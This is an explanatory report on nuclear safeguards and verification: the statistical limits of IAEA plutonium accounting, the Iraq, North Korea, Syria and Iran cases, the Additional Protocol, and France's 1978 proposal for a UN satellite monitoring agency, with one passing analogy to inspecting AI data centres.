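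A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. A large one might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle. The IAEA expects the yearly plutonium balance at such plants to have a measurement error (one standard deviation) of about 1 per cent of throughput.

One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody took anything, the yearly balance would be more than 80 kg too high or too low about one year in three.

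To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of years in which nothing is stolen, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg (1.645 standard deviations). A theft would have to reach about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. Stealing a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

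Even if better instruments cut the error to a tenth of its size, the smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect would still be about 26 kg, or three significant quantities. This is because the error grows with the amount of material a plant handles, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. In a laboratory that handles 80 kg a year, the same 1 per cent error would be only 0.8 kg, so the accounts would work well there.

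Closing the accounts every month would make a sudden theft easier to detect. About 667 kg would pass through the plant between balances, the error would be about 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But they would have to estimate what was inside the tanks and pipes while the plant was running, which adds more error. A thief could also avoid detection by taking less than a kilogram each month. And if a tank gauge always reads slightly high, the same error enters every balance and averaging does not remove it.

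In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than its records implied. The gap was about 3 per cent of the total, or nearly 26 significant quantities. Officials attributed most of it to losses to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the plutonium in the spent fuel, and later reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. There was no evidence that anyone had taken the plutonium, but the accounts alone could not have ruled that out.

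At these plants the agency therefore depends heavily on design checks, cameras, its own measuring equipment and inspectors who are present much of the time. Under the INFCIRC/153 formula, the 8,000 kg plant could receive up to about 2,700 person-days of routine inspection a year, or nine person-years. Defenders of this approach point out that a thief would have to get the plutonium out of the building as well as exploit a gap in the accounts. That is a fair reply, and it means that trust in such a plant rests mostly on monitoring the exits. Cochran and other critics conclude that countries without nuclear weapons should not have these plants at all, a position close to that of Lilienthal's group in 1946.

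### The yearly conclusion

Each year the agency reviews everything it has collected about each country and reports its conclusions to its Board. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an article on the Egyptian news site Elbalad.news, gives the results for 2025. The agency applied safeguards in 190 countries, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements, and reached conclusions for 179.

| Group of countries | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
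|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Old exemption for countries with little nuclear material | 11 | None |
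| Outside the NPT, with safeguards on particular items | 3 | Those items stayed in peaceful use |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected plants stayed in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

The remaining country in the total is Iran, which the agency reported on separately. The Additional Protocol is the 1997 model agreement that widens access to undeclared sites and activities. For most countries without an Additional Protocol, the agency vouches only for the material they have declared. Three more NPT members had no safeguards agreement in force, so the agency could draw no conclusions about them.

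The 11 countries without a conclusion have small quantities protocols, which suspend most safeguards in places with little or no nuclear material. The agency standardised the protocol in 1974 and tightened it in 2005, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but some governments kept the old version, which gives inspectors very little information. The agency still reached conclusions for all 189 countries under safeguards in 2023. In 2024 it stopped doing so for countries with the old version, and the number of countries with a conclusion fell to 175. It had decided that its evidence was too weak to support the conclusions it had been drawing for years, even if nothing in those countries had changed. This put some pressure on governments, and four of them (Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia) accepted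 the newer version during 2025.

### The Board and the budget

The outgoing Board picks 13 of the next Board's 35 governments. It chooses the ten members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a set number from each region. The main nuclear powers will always qualify as advanced, so they stay on the Board, but they hold a minority of its seats.

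No member has a veto. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority and the size of the budget by a two-thirds majority. If the Board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it must report this to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also stop the agency's help and ask for the return of material the agency supplied, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties matter little to a country that doesn't need the help, and the Security Council decides whether to impose stronger ones.

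The agency planned to spend €171.4 million of its regular budget on verification in 2026, or 39 per cent of its operating funds. It listed another €51.3 million of verification work and equipment that it wanted but its regular budget did not cover. Its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. In 2023, when they made slightly more visits, they spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 38 people in the field each day.

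This budget is shrinking in real terms, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. Member states froze the budget in euros for 2026, without the usual adjustment for inflation, which the agency had put at 3.8 per cent. The draft for 2027 does the same, according to a May statement by the G-77 and China.

Late payment is a more immediate threat. When the EU commented on the agency's 2025 accounts, members had yet to pay €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they owed for that year. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU (2026). The agency was still operating in November, when it held a symposium on safeguards in Vienna.

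## Where nuclear inspection failed, and how it changed

Four countries did the most to damage confidence in nuclear inspection, and funding was not the main problem in any of them. In Iraq and Syria, the IAEA failed to detect secret nuclear work. In North Korea, it found signs of undeclared plutonium, but the government refused to let inspectors investigate. In Iran, it has missed secret sites, lost access to known ones, and documented violations that other governments could not stop. These failures need different remedies, because more sensitive instruments, for example, are of little use to inspectors who are denied access.

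### Iraq: a secret programme next to the declared one

During the 1980s, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for Iraq's research reactors. Some of it was highly enriched uranium. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the fuel again and correctly found that none was missing. But they had access only to the parts of the site where Iraq had declared nuclear material. In other buildings, Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium.

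Their main method used large magnets to bend a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms of uranium-235 follow a tighter curve than the rest, so a separate container can catch them. The United States had made uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then dropped the method because it was inefficient. Lilienthal's consultants had worried in 1946 that inspectors would overlook a factory that used a new principle, but Iraq used one so old that few analysts expected to see it again.

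After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up the programme and gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the magnets, and satellite images showed trucks moving large objects. In June, inspectors caught up with some of the trucks near Fallujah and photographed the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September, another team found records of bomb design in Baghdad. Guards refused to let them leave with the papers, and the inspectors spent four days in a car park before Iraq gave in. American intelligence had also missed most of the programme, and its wartime target lists included only a few of the sites.

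In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had also begun a rush project to make one bomb from the fuel that inspectors were checking. The inspectors visited about every six months, so Iraq might have extracted much of the uranium before anyone noticed, but the war interrupted the work.

Enforcement was comparatively easy because Iraq had just lost a war and was bound by ceasefire terms that no government would accept in an ordinary treaty. Over the next few years, inspectors destroyed or removed the main equipment of its nuclear programme.

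### North Korea: a discrepancy and a closed door

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear declaration until 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when someone last separated the plutonium. The results pointed to several separations over about three years. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared, but the samples couldn't show how much.

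The waste from those separations could have settled the question. American satellite images showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that seemed to hold such waste, and North Korea had tried to disguise both. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director-general, asked for a special inspection. The agency can request one, in addition to its routine visits, when a government's information is not enough for the agency to do its job. The model agreement had included this power since 1971, but the agency had never tried to use it against a government's wishes.

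Blix's staff showed the American images to the Board in a closed meeting on 22 February. The agency had no satellites, so the Board had to judge North Korea on images that one member's intelligence service had selected. The laboratory results made this easier to accept, because they came from the agency's own samples and supported the same conclusion. The Board backed the request and gave North Korea a month to comply.

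North Korea said the sites were military and announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they wanted to measure. Inspectors could have used those measurements to learn whether North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in earlier years.

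The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the freeze but did not get into the waste sites. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

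### What the Additional Protocol changed

Iraq had shown that a government could hide a weapons programme while its declared accounts were in order. The IAEA and its members spent much of the 1990s trying to fix this. An AI inspectorate that visited only the data centres governments chose to declare would have the same weakness.

The reforms began with powers the International Atomic Energy Agency already had. In 1992 its Board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. It also asked governments to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule had let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency started collecting dust from surfaces at declared plants, as it had done in North Korea, and later began buying commercial satellite images.

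Other changes needed each government's consent, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol. A government that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then look for inconsistencies, such as a country making many centrifuge rotors but declaring no enrichment plant.

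The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit places that routine inspections don't cover. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. Inside a nuclear site they can ask to see any building. Elsewhere in the country, their visits are limited mainly to resolving a question or taking samples. Governments can insist on managed access, which lets a site's owner shield unrelated secrets during a visit. The owner might cover a control panel, for instance, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

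Environmental sampling is especially useful on these visits because uranium dust is hard to remove completely. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle and tell whether someone has enriched the uranium. It can't necessarily tell who brought the particle there, or when.

Inspectors compare all this with outside information, including trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and tips from governments. It can direct them to an undeclared site, but it makes the agency partly dependent on governments with their own interests in the result.

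South Korea is an encouraging example. In 2004, soon after its Additional Protocol took effect, it admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. But governments can refuse such a protocol, and neither North Korea nor Assad's Syria brought one into force.

### Syria: a reactor that others found first

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The IAEA did not learn of the allegation that it had been a nuclear reactor until April 2008, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). By then Syria had cleared the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria said came from the bombs. Syria then refused to engage substantively, according to World Nuclear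 News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building "was very likely" a reactor.

The agency never called for a special inspection in Syria, though Syria gave it reason to. Another refusal might have made its power to call such inspections look even weaker. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, according to KUNC's *Syria Nuclear Probe Heads To U.N. Security Council* (2011). Russia and China were among those voting against. Hibbs (2011), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, linked Russia's vote to its anger at NATO's support for regime change in Libya and to its good relations with Damascus. He also noted that some supporters of the resolution doubted the American claim that a destroyed reactor threatened world peace. The Council adopted no resolution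 on the reactor.

The case moved again only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. In July 2026 the new government told the agency that it had found undeclared nuclear material, and Grossi visited the following month (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. It included 8,808 fuel rods, according to the Turkish news report *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, Esed rejimi döneminden kalan Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*. The agency also established that Syria had hidden a plant for making the fuel and a place to store it, according to *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Syria had declared none of these.

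In September the Board agreed without objection that Syria was no longer in breach (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The reactor's purpose remains disputed. Grossi said it could have made material for weapons. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggests the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea (Arab News, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*).

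### Iran: from disclosure to lost access

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Keeping Natanz secret was not itself a breach, because Iran still followed the old 180-day rule for submitting designs. But Iran soon admitted that it had imported uranium and tested centrifuges without reporting either, as part of an enrichment effort that had begun 18 years earlier. Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan, and tests on Pakistani parts largely supported this explanation.

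The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005. Five months later, with Russia and China voting in favour, it reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it did not. Iran kept enriching, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers went well beyond ordinary safeguards. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, keep no more than 300 kg of it in gas form and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. Disputes over access to a suspicious site could last no more than 24 days. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The American government estimated that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from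 two or three months.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran started exceeding the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The agency could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

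On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again, mainly for failing to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The timeline below draws mainly on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

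| Date | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The agency stops inspections and withdraws its staff for safety |
| July 2025 | Iran passes a law suspending cooperation |
| September 2025 | Iran and the agency sign an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections |
| November 2025 | Inspectors have returned to many undamaged sites, but Iran ends the Cairo agreement after a critical Board resolution |
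| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and inspections stop |
| June 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power station |
| September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council |
| November 2026 | Grossi reports that Bushehr was the only place inspected in the previous quarter |

Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed nuclear plants by 19 November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the attacks began. That stock contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month but has not checked this stock for 17 months. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran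 to UN Security Council*) but can't confirm this.

Satellite images have only partly made up for the lack of inspections. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Not knowing this is dangerous, but it is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

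Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that the June 2025 attacks made safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States reply that the agency sees no technical reason to stay away. Iran's objection is weak for the 13 declared facilities that, by the agency's count, the attacks did not affect, yet in 2026 inspectors have mostly been able to visit only Bushehr. Iran's security concern is harder to dismiss, because two governments bombed plants that Iran had declared to inspectors, and a fresh inventory could help them choose their next targets. Soviet leaders had a similar reason to fear the uranium survey in the Baruch Plan.

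### From the inspector to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors cannot punish a government. They report a suspected violation to the director-general, who passes it to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, the case goes to the Security Council, where a binding decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

The Board has a lot of discretion. Neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance, as *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out. In 2004 the Board expressed serious concern about South Korea's secret experiments but made no finding of non-compliance. This discretion lets the Board treat countries that confess more gently than those that cover up, but it can also lead to complaints about double standards.

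The Board can also delay. The Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it put off reporting Iran three times after the June 2025 finding, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments that proposed the referral say the delay was meant to give Iran time to cooperate. Russia and China joined Iran in calling the referral legally baseless.

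| Country | Board's finding | Report to the Security Council | The Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | July 1991 | Had already ordered disarmament after the war |
| North Korea | April 1993 | April 1993 | A request to reconsider, with no sanctions until 2006 |
| Iran | September 2005 | February 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | June 2011 | No resolution |
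| Iran | June 2025 | September 2026 | New action unlikely, since Russia and China can veto it |

The 2015 agreement with Iran included a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. If one of the parties complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no member could use its veto to block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was legal. The mechanism worked as designed, but it did not get inspectors back into the bombed plants.

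### Whether safeguards have deterred or delayed anyone

The four cases can't show how often safeguards fail, because a list of scandals is a biased sample. A government that gives up the idea of a bomb because it expects inspectors to catch it may leave no secret plant to find and no Board vote to record.

These cases offer some evidence that safeguards can delay a weapons program and give warning of it. Iraq spent about a decade on costly secret methods and had no bomb by 1991. It might have moved faster if it could have used its declared reactors and fuel freely, although Israel's bombing of its main reactor in 1981 also set it back. North Korea's plutonium plants stood idle for eight years while inspectors watched them. North Korea had to expel the inspectors before it could use the stored fuel, which gave other governments almost four years' warning of its first test, though they failed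 to stop it.

While the limits and inspections of the 2015 nuclear agreement were in force, Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Seven years after the United States withdrew, Iran had more than 400 kg. This is good evidence that the agreement as a whole restrained Iran, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inspection, because the agreement also offered relief from sanctions.

Inspectors can also show that a suspicion is wrong. They returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported by March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search later confirmed that Iraq had not revived the programme.

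It is harder to establish that inspection deters governments from seeking a bomb. Far fewer countries have one than President Kennedy feared, but alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and American pressure could explain much of that. Comparing countries that accepted inspection with those that refused doesn't settle the question either, because governments that don't want a bomb have the least reason to refuse. Better evidence would be internal records showing that leaders dropped or postponed a programme because they expected inspectors to find it. Iran might be such a case. The agency believes that Iran's organised work on bomb design ended in 2003, after the exposure of Natanz brought inspectors in, but American troops invaded neighbouring Iraq the same year, which could also explain why the work stopped.

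## France's 1978 proposal for a UN satellite agency

On 25 May 1978, at a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA), a UN agency that could eventually have taken its own satellite photographs. Dupuy (1984), in *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*, quotes him as wanting disarmament to proceed "under the control of all and for the benefit of all". The French word *contrôle* usually means checking, so he was asking for all countries to share in verification. In February 1993, when the IAEA's Board considered whether North Korea was hiding nuclear waste, it still had to rely on photographs that American intelligence had selected.

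The French Government (1978) explained the problem in a memorandum five days later. Two countries could photograph any part of the Earth whenever they chose. The memorandum didn't name them, but they were the United States and the Soviet Union, and both used their satellites to spy and to check that the other was keeping their arms agreements. Other governments had also signed arms treaties but had no comparable way to check compliance. If a superpower accused a country of cheating, the rest of the world had to judge from whatever pictures the accuser released.

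### Earlier plans for shared surveillance

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other plans of all their military sites and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as an espionage plot, according to *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn 1987), a review that argues for a UN satellite system. Within a few years both countries had satellites that could take many of the same photographs without permission, but they kept the pictures to themselves.

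In 1955, before anyone had put a satellite into orbit, Richard Leghorn, an American air force officer and reconnaissance expert, suggested that the UN should benefit from the spy satellites the Pentagon was considering. In 1958, at talks on preventing surprise attacks, Western governments officially proposed an international disarmament organisation with its own satellite. The satellite would weigh 115 kg and show details about 5 metres across from a height of 200 km. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California also considered an international system but gave up on it because they decided it would cost as much as the defence establishment itself.

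Later plans differed on whether the body that collected the evidence should also judge it. Jerome Morenoff, an American lawyer, proposed a UN Reconnaissance Agency in 1967 that would do both. Ushioda (1992), in *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law*, contrasts this with a 1974 plan by Alva Myrdal, a Swedish disarmament expert. Myrdal's agency would begin as a clearing house for information from governments and leave any verdict to the Security Council. In 1976, scientists at a conference of the Pugwash movement, which brought together researchers from East and West, discussed a system that would be run by about a dozen countries without nuclear weapons and would give its pictures to everyone.

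The French plan was closest to Myrdal's, since it also started small and kept evidence separate from judgement. But it came from a government with a space programme, so it received much more official attention than the earlier private proposals.

### What France proposed

The first of ISMA's two functions would have been to help monitor arms agreements. Its staff would list the treaties already in force, identify those that satellites could help check, and offer the agency's services to the parties. Every party to a treaty would have to accept, so a single government could block the agency's involvement even if the treaty had dozens of members. For future treaties, the agency would write standard clauses that negotiators could include.

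Its second function was to investigate particular incidents. A government could complain to the agency if it had good reason to think that another state was breaking a treaty they shared, or was endangering its security. The agency could then investigate only if the accused state consented. Otherwise, the Security Council could act under Article 34 of the UN Charter, which lets it investigate disputes that might threaten peace. A permanent member could normally veto that.

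This need for consent is the strangest part of the plan. Inspectors need a government's permission to enter a site, but a satellite can photograph a missile base without it. American and Soviet satellites were already doing this worldwide, and Dupuy points out that no country had told either government that this violated its sovereignty. France wanted to reduce the superpowers' advantage, yet its agency would have had much less freedom to look than they did, especially at the governments with the most to hide.

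The rule had some merit. Many governments might have refused to join an agency that could photograph them at a rival's request, and the other members could have learned something from a country's refusal to be photographed. France also softened the rule in a June 1979 working paper. Countries would consent, when they joined, to the agency photographing their territory for a reference archive, as long as the pictures did not affect their vital interests. In a crisis, analysts could compare new images with the old ones, though this arrangement covered only countries that joined.

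France wanted ISMA to be a specialised agency, a separate organisation linked to the UN, like the World Health Organization. Any UN member could join. The agency would have an assembly of all its members, a smaller body with balanced regional representation, and a technical staff to analyse the images. An arbitration committee would handle disputes between governments, or between a government and the agency, that could not be settled another way.

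The agency's money would come partly from compulsory contributions, as in the UN. Members could also give money voluntarily or lend satellites and other equipment, and states that used the agency to monitor their own treaty could pay it a fee. Dupuy suggested giving members votes in proportion to what they paid. He feared that members who contributed nothing might otherwise make decisions the agency had no means to carry out.

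### Three stages towards independence

France expected satellites to be too expensive to buy at the start, so it proposed to build up the agency in three stages.

1. The agency has a processing centre, where its own analysts study images that governments with satellites supply.
2. It adds receiving stations on the ground, which collect data directly from those governments' satellites.
3. It acquires satellites of its own.

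Each stage would have made the agency harder to mislead. In the first, its analysts could interpret images themselves, but they would see only what governments chose to send, and a supplier could leave out an awkward image or reduce its quality. Receiving stations would remove some of these opportunities because the data would come straight from the satellite, though the satellite's owner would still decide where to point the camera. The agency could choose what to photograph and when only if it had its own satellites.

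This order was difficult because the agency would need the superpowers most at the beginning. Dupuy saw no reason for them to hand over information that gave them such an advantage, except perhaps to test how their allies would react to it. They already had all the pictures they wanted and had no duty to share them. He thought France or a group of European countries might become another supplier as their space programmes developed. In the second stage, the agency might also use civilian satellites such as the American Landsat, which surveyed natural resources, or France's planned SPOT system. These would make it less dependent on the military, but their pictures were not yet sharp enough for much of the work.

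### What the UN experts thought satellites could see

In December 1978 the General Assembly asked for an expert study of the plan, with both superpowers abstaining. Hubert Bortzmeyer, a technical adviser at the French space agency, chaired the group. The other 12 members came from Argentina, Austria, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Italy, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, Tunisia, Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) and Yugoslavia. Neither superpower had a member in the group, so the experts had to judge the most advanced satellites without official help from the governments that ran them. Robert Perry, a verification specialist from RAND, did help in a personal capacity.

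The United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) contains the preliminary conclusions. The full 120-page report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), followed in August 1981.

The experts wanted two kinds of image, which differed in resolution, roughly the size of the smallest detail a picture can show. Area surveillance, at 3 to 5 metres, would find large weapon systems and military sites. "Close-look" images, at about half a metre, would let analysts describe most types of weapon fairly accurately. According to a Canadian study that Dorn summarises, done for a later satellite project, an analyst needs a resolution of 2 metres to detect a tank 4 metres wide, 1 metre to tell whether it has tracks or wheels, half a metre to recognise it, and 25 cm to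 identify it.

In 1979 only a few national systems could take close-look pictures. Civilian satellites could not reliably identify weapons, but the experts expected them soon to be nearly as capable as some military area-surveillance satellites. The experts were counting on civilian demand for better images to lead to some of the development that the agency would otherwise have to do itself.

In a crisis, close-look satellites might detect an army building up near a border, identify warships and count the aircraft of each type at an air base. But the pictures would have to arrive in time, and a two-week approval process would be too slow for a six-day war. The agency's speed would depend on how many satellites it had, how easily it could move them and how quickly its members could agree to use them.

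Ordinary cameras also don't work through clouds or in darkness, but radar does. *Space-based radar for the United Nations's international satellite monitoring agency* (1984), an engineering article, explored a possible radar satellite for ISMA, including its weight and cost.

Satellites could not monitor compliance with some treaties, and the experts gave the example of the 1971 treaty against putting nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. For others, including the NPT and the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, satellites could supply useful evidence but could not verify compliance on their own. A satellite can photograph a reprocessing plant, for example, but can't measure the plutonium in its tanks, so ISMA would have had to work with the IAEA.

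Ushioda later assessed 21 arms agreements and drafts in more detail. The table below counts her judgements of how useful satellites would be for monitoring each one.

| Usefulness of satellites | Treaties among many countries | US-Soviet treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Technically feasible | 7 | 6 |
| Useful only as a supplement | 2 | 0 |
| Doubtful or uncertain | 2 | 0 |
| Impossible or nearly so | 4 | 0 |

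Satellites suited all six treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that already had them. This was probably because their negotiators knew what the satellites could detect and could choose limits to match. Governments without satellites needed the agency more, but it could do less for many of their treaties. The seven treaties in the first row include the NPT, so "feasible" means only that satellites could contribute. Ushioda's assessment is not entirely independent of the UN study, because her thesis supervisor, Ivan Vlasic, had been the legal consultant to the study's experts.

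### Legal to watch, harder to use

The UN experts concluded that nothing in international law prohibited an international organisation from monitoring countries by satellite. This was a fairly safe conclusion, since the 1967 Outer Space Treaty allows countries to use space freely and provides for international organisations to operate there too. By the end of the 1960s, according to Ushioda, states had also largely settled whether military reconnaissance satellites were legal. They still disagreed about who should receive the pictures.

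Using the pictures to enforce a particular treaty was a separate problem, because each treaty had its own rules on verification. The Antarctic Treaty gives the right of inspection only to certain members, who would all have to agree to change this. The ocean-floor treaty already allowed members to check compliance through international procedures within the UN, so it would have been one of the easiest for ISMA to monitor legally, but satellites could not see the ocean floor.

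To get around the stricter treaties, the experts suggested that ISMA's founding agreement could let members treat the agency's satellites as their own national technical means. A government without satellites could then order pictures much as the American government did, without amending the treaty it wanted to check. Nor would every party to the treaty have had to accept the agency's help, as the French memorandum required.

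ISMA would still have needed consent to monitor a country. In Ushioda's view, it could monitor one member at another's request only if the member being monitored had given general permission in advance or made a special agreement. A non-member would have to agree separately. She therefore recommended a founding treaty that allowed the agency to monitor any member's territory in a crisis. That would have made ISMA much more useful, but also given nervous governments a reason not to join.

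The experts also doubted that a specialised agency was the right form, because such agencies work with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and ISMA's security work went beyond that council's role. They considered putting it under the General Assembly, but thought an ordinary Assembly resolution was too informal a basis for such sensitive work. Putting it under the Security Council would have exposed it to the veto. Ushioda infers that they preferred an arrangement like the IAEA's, in which the agency has its own founding treaty and reports to the General Assembly.

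### Who would see the images, and who would judge them

Under the French plan, ISMA's reports would describe what the images showed, such as the size of a troop movement, the type of equipment involved or whether a demilitarised zone was still empty. ISMA would not say whether a country had broken a treaty. Another UN body, most likely the Security Council, would decide what the findings meant and whether to act. Dupuy agreed with separating these roles, noting that experts can interpret the same image differently and may need to check on the ground before they can be sure.

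The agency's analysts would often have seen vehicles without knowing what they carried, as with the traffic at Isfahan in 2026. This would have been a serious limitation, because the agency would have had no inspectors to send. It could have directed another organisation's inspectors to a suspicious place if that organisation had the right to enter it.

France did not plan to distribute the raw data. Most countries lacked the specialists to interpret it, so sharing it would have favoured those that had them. This left open whether the agency's written reports would go to all its members, or only to the governments directly concerned and, in a crisis, the Security Council.

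Governments had been arguing about a similar question in a UN committee on the peaceful uses of space, over who could receive satellite data on a country's natural resources. The Soviet Union's allies and some developing countries wanted to restrict access to data on their own resources, while the United States, Britain, Sweden and others wanted to share it widely. Military pictures were even more sensitive. Dupuy expected that most countries would be glad to learn about their neighbours through ISMA but might object to their neighbours learning about them.

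Restricted reports would have protected military secrets, but other members would have had to trust a summary whose evidence they couldn't examine. Wider distribution would have made biased or careless analysis easier to expose, but it would have given potential attackers more information about their targets. The experts didn't resolve this trade-off in their preliminary report and called for careful study of how to share and protect sensitive data.

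### What the agency would have cost

Dorn gives the UN experts' main cost estimates in 1980 dollars. US consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since then, so the last column shows each figure multiplied by four.

| Item | 1980 dollars | Approximate dollars today |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: setting up the processing centre | $8 million | $32 million |
| Stage 1: running it for a year, without the cost of buying images | $25–30 million | $100–120 million |
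| Stage 2: building ten receiving stations | $60–80 million | $240–320 million |
| Stage 3: three satellites | About $1 billion | $4 billion |
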